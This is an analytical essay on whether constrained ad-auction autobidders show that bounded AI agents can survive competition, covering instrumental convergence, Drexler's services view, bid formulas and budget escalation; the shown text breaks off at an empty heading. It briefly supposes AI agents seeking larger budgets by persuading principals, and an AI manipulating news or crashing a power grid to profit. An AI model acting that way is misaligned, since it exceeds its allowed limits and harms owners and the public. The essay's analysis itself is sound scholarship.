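# What constrained ad autobidding does and does not show about bounded AI agents in competitive markets

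## The claim about bounded agents, and how an autobidder works

Autobidding is the use of software to bid in online advertising auctions on an advertiser's behalf. When a person types a search or opens a page, the platform auctions the advertising space, and each advertiser's software enters a bid before the page has finished loading. The advertiser gives the software, or autobidder, a goal, such as maximizing sales, and one or two limits, such as a daily budget or an average price per sale. The autobidder then works out a bid for each auction. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers at Google, describes budget optimization as the oldest product of this kind. The advertiser supplies a daily budget and a list of keywords, and the software buys as many clicks as it can. Later products aim for sales and sign-ups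 instead of clicks.

Autobidders are also automated agents with spending limits, and they compete every day for real money. They can therefore provide evidence on the wider question of whether AI agents with bounded objectives must lose out to agents with open-ended ones in a competitive market. An objective is bounded if it has a built-in limit or if the agent is limited in how it may pursue it. An objective is open-ended if more is always better and nothing limits the resources the agent uses.

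### Why competition might favour open-ended agents

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted", even where their goals look harmless. A year earlier, Omohundro (2007) had named four such drives in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2014 as instrumental convergence. He argued that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to preserve itself, become more capable and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal.

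The argument then adds competition. Suppose two agents sell the same service. One stops at a spending limit, and the other spends whatever will bring in more business and reinvests the proceeds. If the second grows faster, market selection favours it, because successful agents gain share or are imitated, while unsuccessful ones shrink or disappear. Dan Hendrycks has developed this part of the worry into an account of natural selection among AI systems. Pressure can also come from customers. AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and because users want it, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This is a stronger reason to expect more agents than to expect open-ended ones, since an agent can plan and act at length in pursuit of a limited goal.

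In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler took the opposite view. He expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each performing a task, and argued that practical tasks are naturally limited in scope and duration. Instrumental convergence applies only to goals without such limits. In his example, Google's translation system has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating, and making the system more intelligent would not widen that goal. Gathering extra resources for such a task is wasteful, so developers who compare versions of a system on the task will discard those that do it. Competition therefore pushes systems towards a tighter focus.

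Drexler also expected people to keep strategic decisions for themselves. The need for speed favours handing tactical choices to AI, as in missile guidance and financial trading. Strategic decisions allow more time, and an AI system able to make an excellent decision could just as well offer a person excellent options. Autobidding fits this division closely. The software sets a bid in a fraction of a second, and the advertiser decides how much to spend and what a sale is worth.

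The two pictures differ in who selects AI systems and by what measure. Competition removes resource-seeking as an expense if buyers choose systems by how well and how cheaply they do a fixed task, but rewards it if the systems that accumulate the most are the ones that spread. Drexler recognized the second possibility. He described a system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts, which could make a bet against a company or market pay off by manipulating news or crashing a power grid. He also thought that unconstrained profit maximization by autonomous corporations could create enormous risks. His reply to the worry therefore holds for markets in which people buy bounded tasks, but it doesn't establish how much of the economy will work that way.

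### The argument from autobidding

Ad auctions supply a case in which bounded agents already compete. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows.

1. Autobidders have bounded objectives. Each works under a budget, a limit on average cost per result, or both, and these limits often change what it bids.
2. Autobidders compete for the same advertising space with one another and with bidders whose objectives have fewer limits.
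3. The competition has consequences. A bidder that loses auctions gets no advertising, and an advertiser can abandon software that serves it badly.
4. Bounded autobidders have nevertheless survived, and advertisers use them widely.
5. AI agents in other competitive markets will work under conditions like those of ad auctions, in the respects that explain this survival.

Conclusion: AI agents with bounded objectives need not lose out to agents with open-ended ones.

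Premises 1 to 4, if true, refute the claim that competition always eliminates bounded agents, because one lasting exception is enough. The conclusion does not predict that bounded agents will win, or even that they will usually survive. Premises 1 to 4 also do not cover agents that can write software, hire people or move money between accounts. Extending the argument from advertising to such agents depends on premise 5, which is by far the most doubtful of the five.

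The earlier premises have weak points too. Premise 1 requires limits that bind, meaning they change the agent's choice. A budget that the campaign never exhausts is slack, and an agent with only slack limits behaves like an unlimited one. Premise 2 requires real rivals with fewer limits. If every advertiser in a market uses software with the same kinds of limits, that software's survival shows little about how it would fare against anything else.

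"Bounded" can also mean three different things. A resource cap, such as a budget of $500 a day, limits how much an agent can spend regardless of what it gets in return. A limit on cost per result, such as an average of $10 per sale, ties spending to success, so an agent that finds twice as many sales at that price may spend twice as much. *Cost Per Action Constrained Auctions* (2018) formally distinguishes a budget, which keeps the bidder's payments below a fixed sum, from a cost limit, which keeps them below a multiple of the value won. A cost limit without a budget therefore does not cap the agent's size. The third kind of bound is a target at which the agent stops, such as 40 sales this week.

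Autobidders have resource caps and cost limits, but no level of results that counts as enough. *About Target CPA bidding*, Google's help page for one of the most familiar products, describes the aim as getting as many conversions as possible within the budget at the advertiser's chosen average cost. (A conversion is a result the advertiser cares about, such as a sale or a sign-up, and CPA stands for cost per acquisition.) Aggarwal and colleagues mention that some autobidders can guarantee a number of wins, but that number is a minimum. An advertiser that has sold all its stock can pause the campaign, but it is then the advertiser who decides that there have been enough sales, and that decision is not part of the software's objective.

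This affects how far the case supports Drexler. LessWrong's *AI Services*, a short reference entry on his proposal, defines a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". An autobidder uses bounded resources, but its results have no upper bound. It fits better with the looser wording of Drexler's talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), which mentions bounded time and resources but not bounded results. Drexler also recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a narrow goal such as playing the best possible chess could be served by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. "As many conversions as possible" is likewise a narrow goal with no upper limit, so whatever keeps an autobidder small has to come from the limits placed on it and from how little it can do.

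"Survived", in premise 4, is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the type of agent stays in use, that the agent keeps its market share, or that its limit stays the same. Suppose a shop's autobidder has a target of $10 per sale, and competition pushes up the price of advertising. The shop might keep the $10 target and win fewer auctions, so the type of agent stays in use but loses market share. Or it might raise the target to $15 and keep its share, but with a looser limit. Google warns advertisers about this trade-off, saying that a target set too low may lead them to forgo clicks that could have become conversions. The loosening of limits is the most serious of these outcomes for the question about AI agents, since a market could be full of nominally bounded agents whose bounds had moved wherever competition required. Figures on how many advertisers use autobidders show only whether the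 type stays in use.

### From the advertiser's instructions to a bid

Each ad results from decisions at three layers. The advertiser is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, and it reports a goal and its limits. The autobidder converts these into bids, which the auction uses to pick a winner and set a price. Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, model this as a game in which advertisers first report their targets and the autobidders then bid against one another until none can win more value without breaking its limit. An advertiser may report a target that differs from its true one, but the autobidder takes the reported target as given.

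Many studies assume a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays an amount set by the runner-up's bid. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) calls this rule widely adopted. If the bids are $3, $2 and $1, the first bidder wins and pays $2. It would still pay $2 if it had bid $5, so a bidder's own bid determines which auctions it wins but not the price it pays. Auction theorists call such an auction truthful. Under the definition that *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (2023) adopts from earlier work, this means that an ordinary profit-seeking bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it, whatever the others bid.

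To bid, the autobidder needs an estimate of what the ad space is worth, which it gets by predicting how likely the ad is to lead to a conversion. Google's *About Smart Bidding*, which covers the company's family of autobidders, lists the signals used in this prediction, including device, location, browser, the words of the search and the time of day. A restaurant's bid might change for someone searching at 8 p.m. on a Thursday, when people are more likely to book a table for the weekend. If every conversion counts equally, an ad with a 5 percent chance of producing one is worth 0.05 conversions. If some conversions are worth more than others, the software multiplies the chance by the monetary value of the sale.

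Aggarwal and colleagues state the bidder's problem in a form that covers most products. Write v_j for the value of ad opportunity j, p_j for its price, and x_j for the outcome, which is 1 if the bidder wins and 0 if it loses. The autobidder has to

maximize Σ v_j x_j, the total value won,

subject to Σ p_j x_j ≤ B, so that total payment stays within the budget B,

and Σ v_j x_j ≥ τ × Σ p_j x_j, so that the value won is at least τ (tau) times the payment.

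The number τ is the return the advertiser demands on each dollar. If value is measured in money, τ = 4 means $4 of sales per dollar of advertising, which the industry calls a target ROAS (return on ad spend). If value is measured in conversions, τ = 0.1 means a tenth of a conversion per dollar, or a target CPA (cost per acquisition) of $10. Products differ in which limits they impose. *GAS* (2024), a paper on bidding algorithms, describes the two common cases: some bidders maximize their return under a budget alone, while target-CPA bidders face both a budget and a cost limit.

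The software is a value maximizer, meaning that its payments count toward its constraints but aren't subtracted from the quantity it maximizes. Saving a dollar helps it only if that dollar can buy something else. A profit maximizer, which auction papers call a utility maximizer, maximizes the value it wins minus what it pays.

If the autobidder knew every price in advance, it could solve this problem by picking the best set of ads to buy. It does not know them, but in a truthful auction a simple bid rule leads to the same purchases. Let T be the target cost per unit of value, that is, 1/τ. Aggarwal and colleagues derive

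bid = v × (1 + T·a_T) / (a_T + a_B).

(They write τ where this report writes T. In their bid rule, τ means cost per unit of value, the reciprocal of its meaning in their problem statement.) The symbols a_T and a_B are the shadow prices of the target and the budget, which measure how much more value the bidder could win if each limit were slightly looser. a_B is the extra value from one more dollar of budget, and a_T is the extra value from being allowed to overshoot the target by one dollar in total. A slack limit has a shadow price of zero. For any given pair of shadow prices, the fraction is the same in every auction, so the autobidder multiplies every ad's value by the same number.

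As an example of the rule, suppose 100 conversions are available at each of four prices: $4, $8, $14 and $18. The advertiser sets a target CPA of $10 and has a budget too large to limit its spending. Buying everything at the three lower prices costs $2,600 for 300 conversions, an average of $8.67. That leaves $400 of room under the target. Each $18 conversion uses up $8 of that room, so the autobidder can buy 50 of them, ending with 350 conversions for $3,500, an average of $10. One more dollar of room would buy an eighth of a conversion, so a_T is 1/8. The budget doesn't limit spending, so a_B is zero. The rule then gives a bid of $18 per expected conversion, or 90 cents for an ad with a 5 percent chance of a conversion.

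If the budget is cut to $2,000, the money runs out partway through the $14 group, after about 257 conversions at an average of $7.78. The $10 target is no longer the binding limit, one more dollar would buy a fourteenth of a conversion, and the bid falls to $14. The target doesn't cap what the software will pay for a single conversion in either case. Google tells advertisers that some conversions may cost more than the target and some less, and that the system tries to bring the average into line with it.

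If both shadow prices are zero, the rule divides by zero and gives no finite bid. This happens when the autobidder has already won everything worth winning and neither limit restrains it. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that for a value maximizer at its best strategy, the budget or the return target often binds unless more spending could bring no more value. This supports premise 1, at least in theory, but it also shows how much the autobidder's restraint depends on the limits, because nothing in the objective itself limits spending.

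Nobody knows the shadow prices in advance, because they depend on every price the campaign will face. Autobidders estimate them from past data and correct them as the campaign runs. Santiago Balseiro and Yonatan Gur published a simple method in 2019 for a bidder whose only constraint is a budget. After an auction that cost more than the average the budget allows, the software raises the budget's shadow price, which lowers later bids. After an auction that cost less, it reduces the shadow price. It stops bidding when the budget runs out. The return target is harder to meet exactly. Aggarwal and colleagues report one algorithm for value maximizers that may miss it slightly, and a more refined version that strictly meets both the target and the budget.

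The simple rule of multiplying value by a constant also depends on the auction format. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a higher bid raises the price as well as the chance of winning, and the rule is no longer the best strategy. Google switched its ad exchange, a marketplace for space on other companies' sites, to first-price auctions in 2019. Autobidders also work in these auctions, but they need more complicated rules.

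The shadow prices connect the mathematics to Omohundro's drive for resources. When the budget binds, a_B is above zero, which means that a larger budget would improve the autobidder's result on its objective. An agent with the same objective and a wider range of actions would have a reason to seek a larger budget, perhaps by persuading the advertiser or finding another source of funds. The autobidder has the same incentive, but it stays within its limits because it can only bid and has no means of changing them. An agent that aimed only for a sufficient result would have no further use for money once it had reached that result.

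General AI agents differ from autobidders in four ways that bear on premise 5. An autobidder can do little more than bid, while a general agent may also write code, send messages and make contracts. The platform that runs the auction often runs the autobidder too, but a general agent may belong to a party outside the market operator's control. A general agent may make a few large decisions rather than an autobidder's many small ones. It might also be able to keep its earnings and use them to expand, whereas an autobidder cannot use its successes to gain more resources for itself.

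## Constrained bidders against profit-maximizing bidders

Premise 4 is that bounded autobidders have survived, and the simplest evidence is how many advertisers use them. More than 80 percent of Google's advertisers use automated bidding, according to Google's *Nespresso boosts direct-to-consumer revenue by leveraging AI-powered Search campaigns*, a marketing page from 2024 or earlier. That figure counts every advertiser equally, regardless of spending, and includes users of automated bidding that has no target.

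Other figures measure different things. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) puts autobidding's share of online advertising traffic at more than 80 percent, based on a 2020 source. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that advertisers bought over 90 percent of digital display ads programmatically in 2025. This is the newest figure but also the loosest measure of autobidding, because programmatic buying includes purchases through any software, whether or not it works under a target.

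The closest available figure on spending is for Performance Max, a Google campaign type that automates ad placement, audience selection and bidding. *AI in Google Ads* (Coussons, 2026) cites a June 2025 study of 24,702 campaigns, conducted by the software firm Optmyzr, in which 51 percent of advertisers gave Performance Max more than half their budget. Coussons runs a marketing agency and compiled the figure second-hand, so it is weak evidence about advertisers in general.

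Constrained bidding has also lasted. Google introduced Smart Bidding in 2016, according to PPC Land's trade-press account, *Google Ads marks 25 years with shift from manual campaigns*. The company is still adding to it. Google's *New AI-powered bidding and budgeting innovations in Search and Shopping* describes the 2026 launch of budgets that cover a whole campaign of days or weeks. It also describes a feature, now extended to more campaign types, that lets advertisers relax a target ROAS within a tolerance.

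These figures show that this type of agent has been widely used for years, but none of them measures spending under binding limits, which premise 1 requires. Some of the adoption also reflects what the platform promotes. PPC Land notes that Google's setup process now puts Performance Max first, so an advertiser may end up with an autobidder without comparing it with alternatives.

Premise 2 requires rivals with fewer limits, and there is less evidence for this. Aggarwal and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Golrezaei and others, which found that some buyers in the online ad market behave as if they had a limit on their return. That suggests the market has both constrained and profit-maximizing bidders, but it doesn't show how many there are of each.

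### Why a value maximizer outbids a profit maximizer

An agent with a cost limit usually bids higher than a profit maximizer would. Suppose three conversions are on sale at $2, $6 and $14, and each is worth $10 to the advertiser. A profit maximizer buys the first two for $8 and earns $12. It leaves the third, which would lose $4. A value maximizer with a target CPA of $10 buys all three for $22 and earns $8. It can buy the third, which costs more than it is worth, because the first two are cheap enough to keep the average cost at $7.33, below the target.

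The bid rule in the previous section shows that this is general. If the budget is slack, a_B is zero and the rule becomes

bid = v × (T + 1/a_T),

where v is the expected number of conversions, T the target CPA and a_T the shadow price of the target. A profit maximizer without a budget limit bids v × $10 in a second-price auction, because that is what the ad is worth to it. If the target is also $10, the value maximizer bids the same amount plus v/a_T. Whenever the target binds, a_T is positive and the value maximizer bids more.

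With only three conversions on sale, the autobidder buys them all and still has $8 of room under its target, so the target doesn't bind. If several more conversions are on sale at $18, the autobidder can afford exactly one, which brings its total to $40 for four, an average of $10. As in the earlier example with $18 conversions, a_T is 1/8 and the autobidder bids $18 per expected conversion, while the profit maximizer bids $10. The advertiser's profit falls to zero. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) proves that with a large supply of conversions at varied prices, too, the most a target-CPA bidder will pay for a conversion is never below its target.

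A binding budget can cancel the advantage. The full rule gives a bid above v × T only if a_B is less than 1/T, which here means that another dollar of budget would buy less than a tenth of a conversion. When the budget is tighter than that, the autobidder and a profit maximizer with the same budget both bid less than $10 per conversion. Each multiplies its values by a single number and spends the whole budget on the cheapest conversions, so they bid alike and buy the same ads.

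The contrast is sharpest when the two bidders compete directly. Suppose both enter the original three auctions without budgets, and the highest bids from anyone else are $2, $6 and $14. The profit maximizer bids $10 each time, so the value maximizer now has to pay $10 for each of the first two conversions. That meets its target exactly, so it can't also buy the third for $14. It wins the first two conversions, and the profit maximizer wins none. Neither earns any profit, because the platform collects the full $20 that the two conversions are worth.

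With a target of $9, the profit maximizer wins both conversions instead, because paying $10 for each would put the value maximizer over its limit. The value maximizer therefore displaces its rival only if its target is high enough, and a losing advertiser can always raise its target.

Survival in ad auctions thus tests limits on cost, not limits on how much an agent seeks. The worry about competition concerns agents that always seek more, and in these auctions that describes the value maximizer, which buys until a limit stops it. The profit maximizer has no external limit in the example, but it turns down ads that lose money. An agent instructed to stop at one conversion would buy the $2 conversion and earn $8, as much as the value maximizer earns from three. Autobidding doesn't show whether such an agent could keep its place in a competitive market, because no autobidder has such a stopping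 point.

### Why firms choose constrained agents

The value maximizer in the example earned its owner $4 less than the profit maximizer. One explanation for why a profit-seeking firm would still use one is that the person who bids rarely owns the money. Bichler and Paulsen (2018), in *A principal-agent model of bidding firms in multi-unit auctions*, modelled this problem for auctions of radio spectrum, in which telecoms companies can spend billions of dollars. The managers know roughly what each licence is worth, and they want to win spectrum. The board wants profit but does not know the licences' value.

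The managers' preference reflects their incentives. Bichler and Paulsen quote a consultant's report saying that managers' bonuses usually don't depend on what the company pays for spectrum. Extra spectrum, however, helps the head of marketing advertise a faster network and lets the head of technology build fewer sites. The sums are far too large for the board to give the managers the whole budget and let them keep whatever they save, so it sets a cap, and the managers win as much spectrum as they can within it.

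Fadaei and Bichler (2016), in *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders*, describe the same behaviour in display advertising, where the bidder typically seeks the most valuable set of ad views that its campaign budget allows. They consider this behaviour widespread in business, for the same reason. On this account, firms set budgets because the agent wants to acquire more than its principal does, and they now use with advertising software an arrangement they already used with people.

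A budget alone doesn't always work, however. In Bichler and Paulsen's model, two firms compete for two identical licences, and each values a second licence less than the first, so the efficient outcome is one licence each. The firms' boards would accept this, but their managers bid only for the pair. In a sealed-bid auction where winners pay their own bids, a board cannot always correct this by setting budgets, even if it knows exactly what the licences are worth. In an ascending auction, it can do so by setting the budget for the pair to zero, provided it knows that one licence each is efficient. That amounts to forbidding the manager to buy the pair, which restricts the agent's actions and not just its spending. This is a small model of spectrum auctions, so it illustrates how a budget can fail, but not how often budgets fail in advertising.

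A second explanation is that limits are easy to check. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) points out that an advertiser can tell from its total spending and total conversions whether the software met the target. To check that the software had maximized profit, the advertiser would need to know what every other possible bid would have won and cost. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) adds that profit maximization requires a money value for each click or view, which firms often cannot supply. Many set a budget first and try to get as much as possible for it.

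Average returns also let a firm compare its advertising across websites, television and print. Paes Leme and colleagues concede that, in theory, a firm should instead compare the cost of the most expensive conversion it buys in each place, since that is where moving a dollar would make a difference. But that cost depends on a single purchase, which makes it erratic, and television and print don't provide it at all. Paes Leme and colleagues offer these as possible reasons why the objective is so common, and say there is no consensus. Of these reasons, ease of checking is the most likely to apply to other kinds of AI agent, because it has little to do with auctions. Anyone who delegates spending can check that an agent stayed under a cap more easily than they can check that it got the best possible result.

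Mehta and Perlroth, who both work at Google, found a reason that applies even to a firm that cares only about profit. In their model, the platform announces a second-price auction with a reserve price, the minimum at which it will sell. The advertiser then submits either a marginal bid, which is the most it will pay for any one conversion, or a target CPA. After seeing which one the advertiser chose, the platform may change the reserve price. Economists say a platform has commitment if it can bind itself not to make such a change.

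Suppose a market has one advertiser and 100 conversions, each worth $10 to the advertiser, at prices spread evenly between zero and $10. If the advertiser submits a marginal bid of $10, the platform raises the reserve to $10 and takes the whole gain. The advertiser expects this, so its best bid is $5, which wins 50 conversions at $5 each and earns it $250. If it instead submits a target CPA of $5, the platform collects an average of $5 per conversion whatever the reserve price, so it makes the most money by setting no reserve and selling as many conversions as it can. The advertiser then receives all 100 conversions at an average of $5 and earns $500, while the platform's revenue rises from $250 to $500.

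The advertiser gains because a target reveals less to the platform than a marginal bid does. A marginal bid reveals the most that the advertiser would pay for a conversion, and the platform can charge exactly that. A target fixes only the average price per conversion, so the platform gains by delivering more conversions, which the advertiser also wants. With rival bidders in the market, Mehta and Perlroth still find that a profit-seeking advertiser does better with the target, as long as the platform can adjust reserve prices for each auction and each bidder. The advertiser only has to believe that the platform might change the rules, even if that belief is wrong.

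If the platform can commit, the two formats lead to the same outcome in the one-advertiser model, because the advertiser can choose whichever target produces the bid it wants. Similarly, in the three-conversion example, any target from $4 up to just under $7.33 would make the value maximizer buy only the $2 and $6 conversions, as the profit maximizer does. A firm that wants profit can therefore use a value maximizer without losing the $4, if it knows prices well enough to pick the right target.

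Mehta and Perlroth modelled a single round of play. They note that real advertisers can monitor results over time and that outside auditors check some platforms, and that both reduce the problem. Their result shows that a suspicious advertiser could sensibly prefer a bounded agent, but not how many advertisers choose one for that reason. It also adds to the argument from autobidding a case in which the limit itself improves the principal's profit, which adoption figures can't provide.

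### What happens when every advertiser uses one

An agent that does well against fixed prices might do badly once its rivals respond. *Autobidding with Constraints* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta, 2019), the paper that began much of this research, proved that if all advertisers adopt optimal autobidding, an equilibrium exists under general conditions. In an equilibrium, no autobidder could gain by changing its own bids alone. The proof assumed, in effect, that ties don't occur. Later work removed this assumption by specifying how the auction breaks ties. Dütting and colleagues have since extended the finding to shopping results, where one retailer can win several places on the same page.

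An equilibrium can still give ad slots to the wrong advertisers. Researchers measure this waste using liquid welfare, the sum of the most each advertiser could pay for what it won without breaking its limits. In the previous section's notation, that maximum is the smaller of the advertiser's budget B and the value of what it won divided by τ. The price of anarchy is the liquid welfare of the best possible allocation divided by that of the worst equilibrium. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta showed that this ratio is at most 2 for second-price auctions, so even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare.

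Deng and colleagues give an example that comes close to the limit. Ad A is worth $100 to the first advertiser and nothing to the second, while ad B is worth $99 to the second and nothing to the first. Nobody competes for A, so the first advertiser gets it free. Its autobidder must win at least a dollar of value for each dollar spent, so it can still spend up to $100, and it bids that much for B. Winning B adds nothing to its objective, but the money spent doesn't count against the objective either. The second advertiser can't match the bid without spending more than B is worth to it. Total value is $100, when it could have been $199. A profit maximizer in the first advertiser's position would never have bought B.

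Deng and colleagues also worked out how the ratio changes with the mix of bidders in first-price auctions, and compared their results with earlier ones. They express the results as fractions of the best outcome, which are converted to ratios in the table.

| Bidders in the market | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Value maximizers only | 2 | 2 |
| Both types | about 2.19 | 2 |
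| Profit maximizers only | about 1.16 | 1 |

The second-price column assumes that no bidder uses a dominated bid, one that another bid would always match or beat. Without that assumption, the losses have no upper limit. All the figures are worst cases, and ordinary markets may do much better. Deng and colleagues found that a seller who can accurately predict what ads are worth to each advertiser can bring the ratio down towards 1 by using those predictions to set reserve prices.

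These results show that markets made up of value maximizers, or of both types, can reach a stable outcome without losing most of their value. They don't show which type wins more, so they are of limited use for the question of survival. The ratio adds up value over all advertisers, so a market could meet the bound even if one type won almost nothing. The table also shows how this kind of bounded agent harms everyone else. A second-price auction among profit maximizers gives each ad to whoever values it most, but this is no longer guaranteed when value maximizers enter.

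A platform may find it hard to guide its autobidders to one of the better equilibria. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst is NP-hard in general. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem, and most believe that none exists.

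### Bidding that never settles

Autobidders may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Paes Leme and colleagues studied a simple and realistic rule for adjusting bids. Each autobidder raises its bid multiplier while it wins more value than its target requires for the money spent, and lowers the multiplier when it wins less. With two bidders, the bids always settle, at levels that can depend on the starting bids, but with three bidders they can cycle forever.

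The cycles arise because bidders affect one another's costs. When one autobidder raises its bids, a second pays more and has to cut back. Ads then become cheaper for a third, which raises its bids and drives up the first's costs. Paes Leme and colleagues compare this to a repressilator, a loop of genes in which each suppresses the next and their activity rises and falls in turn. They also proved that larger groups of autobidders can reproduce the behaviour of any logic circuit, so bidding patterns can be very complex.

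Anagnostides and colleagues went further in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, showing that autobidders can be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that a tiny difference in the starting bids grows until long-range prediction is practically impossible. They showed this with a market whose bids imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit well known for chaos. If the software changes its bids in separate steps instead of continuously, two bidders and two ads are enough for chaos, but only if the steps are large. Both papers analyse constructed markets, and neither measures how often live ad auctions behave this way.

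Instability of this kind does little to weaken premise 4. Anagnostides and colleagues cite work by Gaitonde and others (2023) and by Lucier and others (2024) showing that, under certain simple adjustment rules, autobidders still achieve at least half of the best liquid welfare even if they never settle. Autobidders can also stay near their limits despite the cycling. In Paes Leme and colleagues' model, the average amount by which an autobidder misses its target shrinks towards zero over time, provided that its multiplier stays within a fixed range. It can overspend for a while and make up for it later. Bounded agents can therefore remain in a market and stay close to their limits on average, even if nobody can predict which of them will be winning next week.

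### Compliance as an assumption

The equilibrium results assume that autobidders obey their limits. Aggarwal and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the models in their survey assign a payoff of minus infinity to an agent that breaks its budget or return target. Extra conversions cannot make up for that, so breaking a limit is never the best choice, however strong the competition. Bichler and Paulsen treat human bidders similarly. Their model assumes that managers, who might be fired for exceeding the budget, will not overspend.

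The proofs depend on the assumption that autobidders obey their return limits. Dütting and colleagues reach the ratio of 2 in two steps. They first show that the value the advertisers win plus the revenue the platform collects is at least as large as the best possible value, because an advertiser who takes an ad from someone who values it more has to pay enough to cover the loss. They then use the return limits, which keep total payments from exceeding the total value won, to show that value alone must be at least half of the best possible. If autobidders could overspend, the second step would fail and the guarantee would no longer hold.

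These models assume that autobidders stay within their limits, so they can't serve as evidence that limits hold under competitive pressure. The studies of changing bids relax this assumption a little by allowing an autobidder to miss its target while it adjusts. But their autobidders overspend only because they have not yet found the right bid, and they correct the error once they detect it, without ever considering whether they would gain by breaching a limit deliberately.

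If the penalty for overspending were finite, say equal to the value of five conversions, an autobidder would break its budget whenever the extra money would buy more than five. Whether the limit held would then depend on prices and on the other bidders, a dependence that a penalty of minus infinity removes. Finding out whether real autobidders stay within their limits requires looking at how platforms build and control the software and at what campaigns have spent.

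## How advertisers choose budgets and targets in competition

An autobidder that never breaks a limit can still spend far more than it used to, because competition can lead the advertiser to loosen the limit. The shop did this when it raised its $10 target to $15 to keep its share of the market. An auditor could find that every autobidder on a platform had kept to its budget, even if the budgets had grown every year.

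### Two games, one inside the other

In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) describe competition between advertisers as a game with two levels. At the upper level, which they call the metagame, each advertiser gives its autobidder a budget and a maximum bid, either of which can be unlimited. At the lower level, the autobidders compete for ads within those instructions, and advertisers anticipate this competition when choosing them. The metagame is in equilibrium when no advertiser could do better by changing only its own instructions.

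In the model, the platform sells ads by first-price auction, and each autobidder bids the same multiple of its value for every ad. Feng and colleagues chose this setting partly because each set of instructions leads to only one set of prices. Second-price auctions can have several equilibria, which would leave advertisers unsure what a given budget would buy.

Advertisers' preferences are more complex than the instructions they can give an autobidder. An extra click may be worth less to an advertiser that already has many, and giving up an extra dollar may matter more as spending grows, for example because the money could have bought ads on another platform. Some advertisers also have a hard budget, a sum they cannot exceed. The autobidder receives only the declared budget and maximum bid, and buys as much as those limits allow.

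In the simplest example, two advertisers compete for one type of ad space, and both set budgets but no maximum bids. Each autobidder spends its whole budget, and the two share the impressions (showings of an ad) in proportion to what they spend. An advertiser with a $9 budget wins 90 percent of the impressions against a rival with a $1 budget. The price of the whole supply is $10, the sum of the two budgets. To win 99 percent, the advertiser needs a budget of $99, and the price rises to $100.

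The first $9 therefore buys 90 percent of the impressions, and the next $90 buys only 9 percent more. The supply is fixed, so most of the extra money just raises the price. Throughout, both autobidders spend exactly what their advertisers told them to.

### Where escalation stops

Whether an advertiser would set a budget of $99 depends on what the impressions are worth to it. Suppose the whole supply is worth $100 and every impression is worth the same. With a budget of $99, the advertiser gets $99 of value and earns nothing. Its best choice is a budget of $9, which gets it $90 of value and earns it $81.

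Feng and colleagues derive a general condition for this stopping point. With one type of ad space, an advertiser that has not exhausted its hard budget has no reason to raise its declared budget further once

S × (1 − x) ≤ p × R,

where x is the share of the supply it wins, S is the value of winning more (per unit of supply), p is the price and R is what one more dollar costs the advertiser. In the example, S is $100, x is 0.9, p is $10 and R is 1, so both sides equal $10. The factor 1 − x is there because the advertiser's own spending raises the price of everything it buys, which hurts it more the larger its share. If extra clicks lose value as the advertiser wins more of them, S falls. If money becomes more costly to it as spending grows, R rises. Either change makes it stop sooner.

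The rival can respond too. Suppose the supply is also worth $100 to the rival, and both start with budgets of $1, so each wins half the impressions and earns $49. If the first advertiser raises its budget to $9, the rival's best reply is $21. The first advertiser's best reply to that is about $24.83, and the budgets eventually settle at $25 each, where neither advertiser can gain by changing its budget alone. The price is now $50, and each advertiser still wins half the impressions but earns only $25. The budgets could reach this point in other ways, but Feng and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for two such advertisers.

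Two of the three meanings of "survived" in premise 4 hold in this example. The advertisers still use autobidders, and each autobidder has kept its share of the market. The third meaning, that the limit has stayed the same, does not hold because each budget is 25 times what it was.

Escalation can go further in what Feng and colleagues call a high-price equilibrium, where at least one advertiser sets a high maximum bid instead of a budget, which keeps the price high for everyone else. With two advertisers who each value the supply at $100, the equilibrium price can be anywhere from $50 to $100, and at $100 neither earns anything.

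The advertisers stop in all these cases because they have other uses for their money. An advertiser that valued only impressions and had a hard budget of $99 would declare the full $99. Without a hard budget, it would never have a reason to stop, since each extra dollar would win it a slightly larger share. Feng and colleagues exclude such advertisers from their model. The autobidder would be the same in each case, so the advertiser's own reason to stop is what keeps the budget down. Capping an agent's spending therefore does little to restrain a principal whose own objective is open-ended.

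Competition pushes declared budgets down as well as up, and they may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, two advertisers compete for two ads. Each values its favourite ad at $1 and the other at 50 cents, and each has a hard budget of 50 cents. If both declare that budget, each wins its favourite for 50 cents. But either could declare 25 cents and still win its favourite, because the rival values that ad only half as much. Once both have cut their budgets far enough, either one gains by raising its budget again and also buying part of the other's favourite. Feng and colleagues prove that no pair of definite instructions is stable in this example.

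### How much value the market loses

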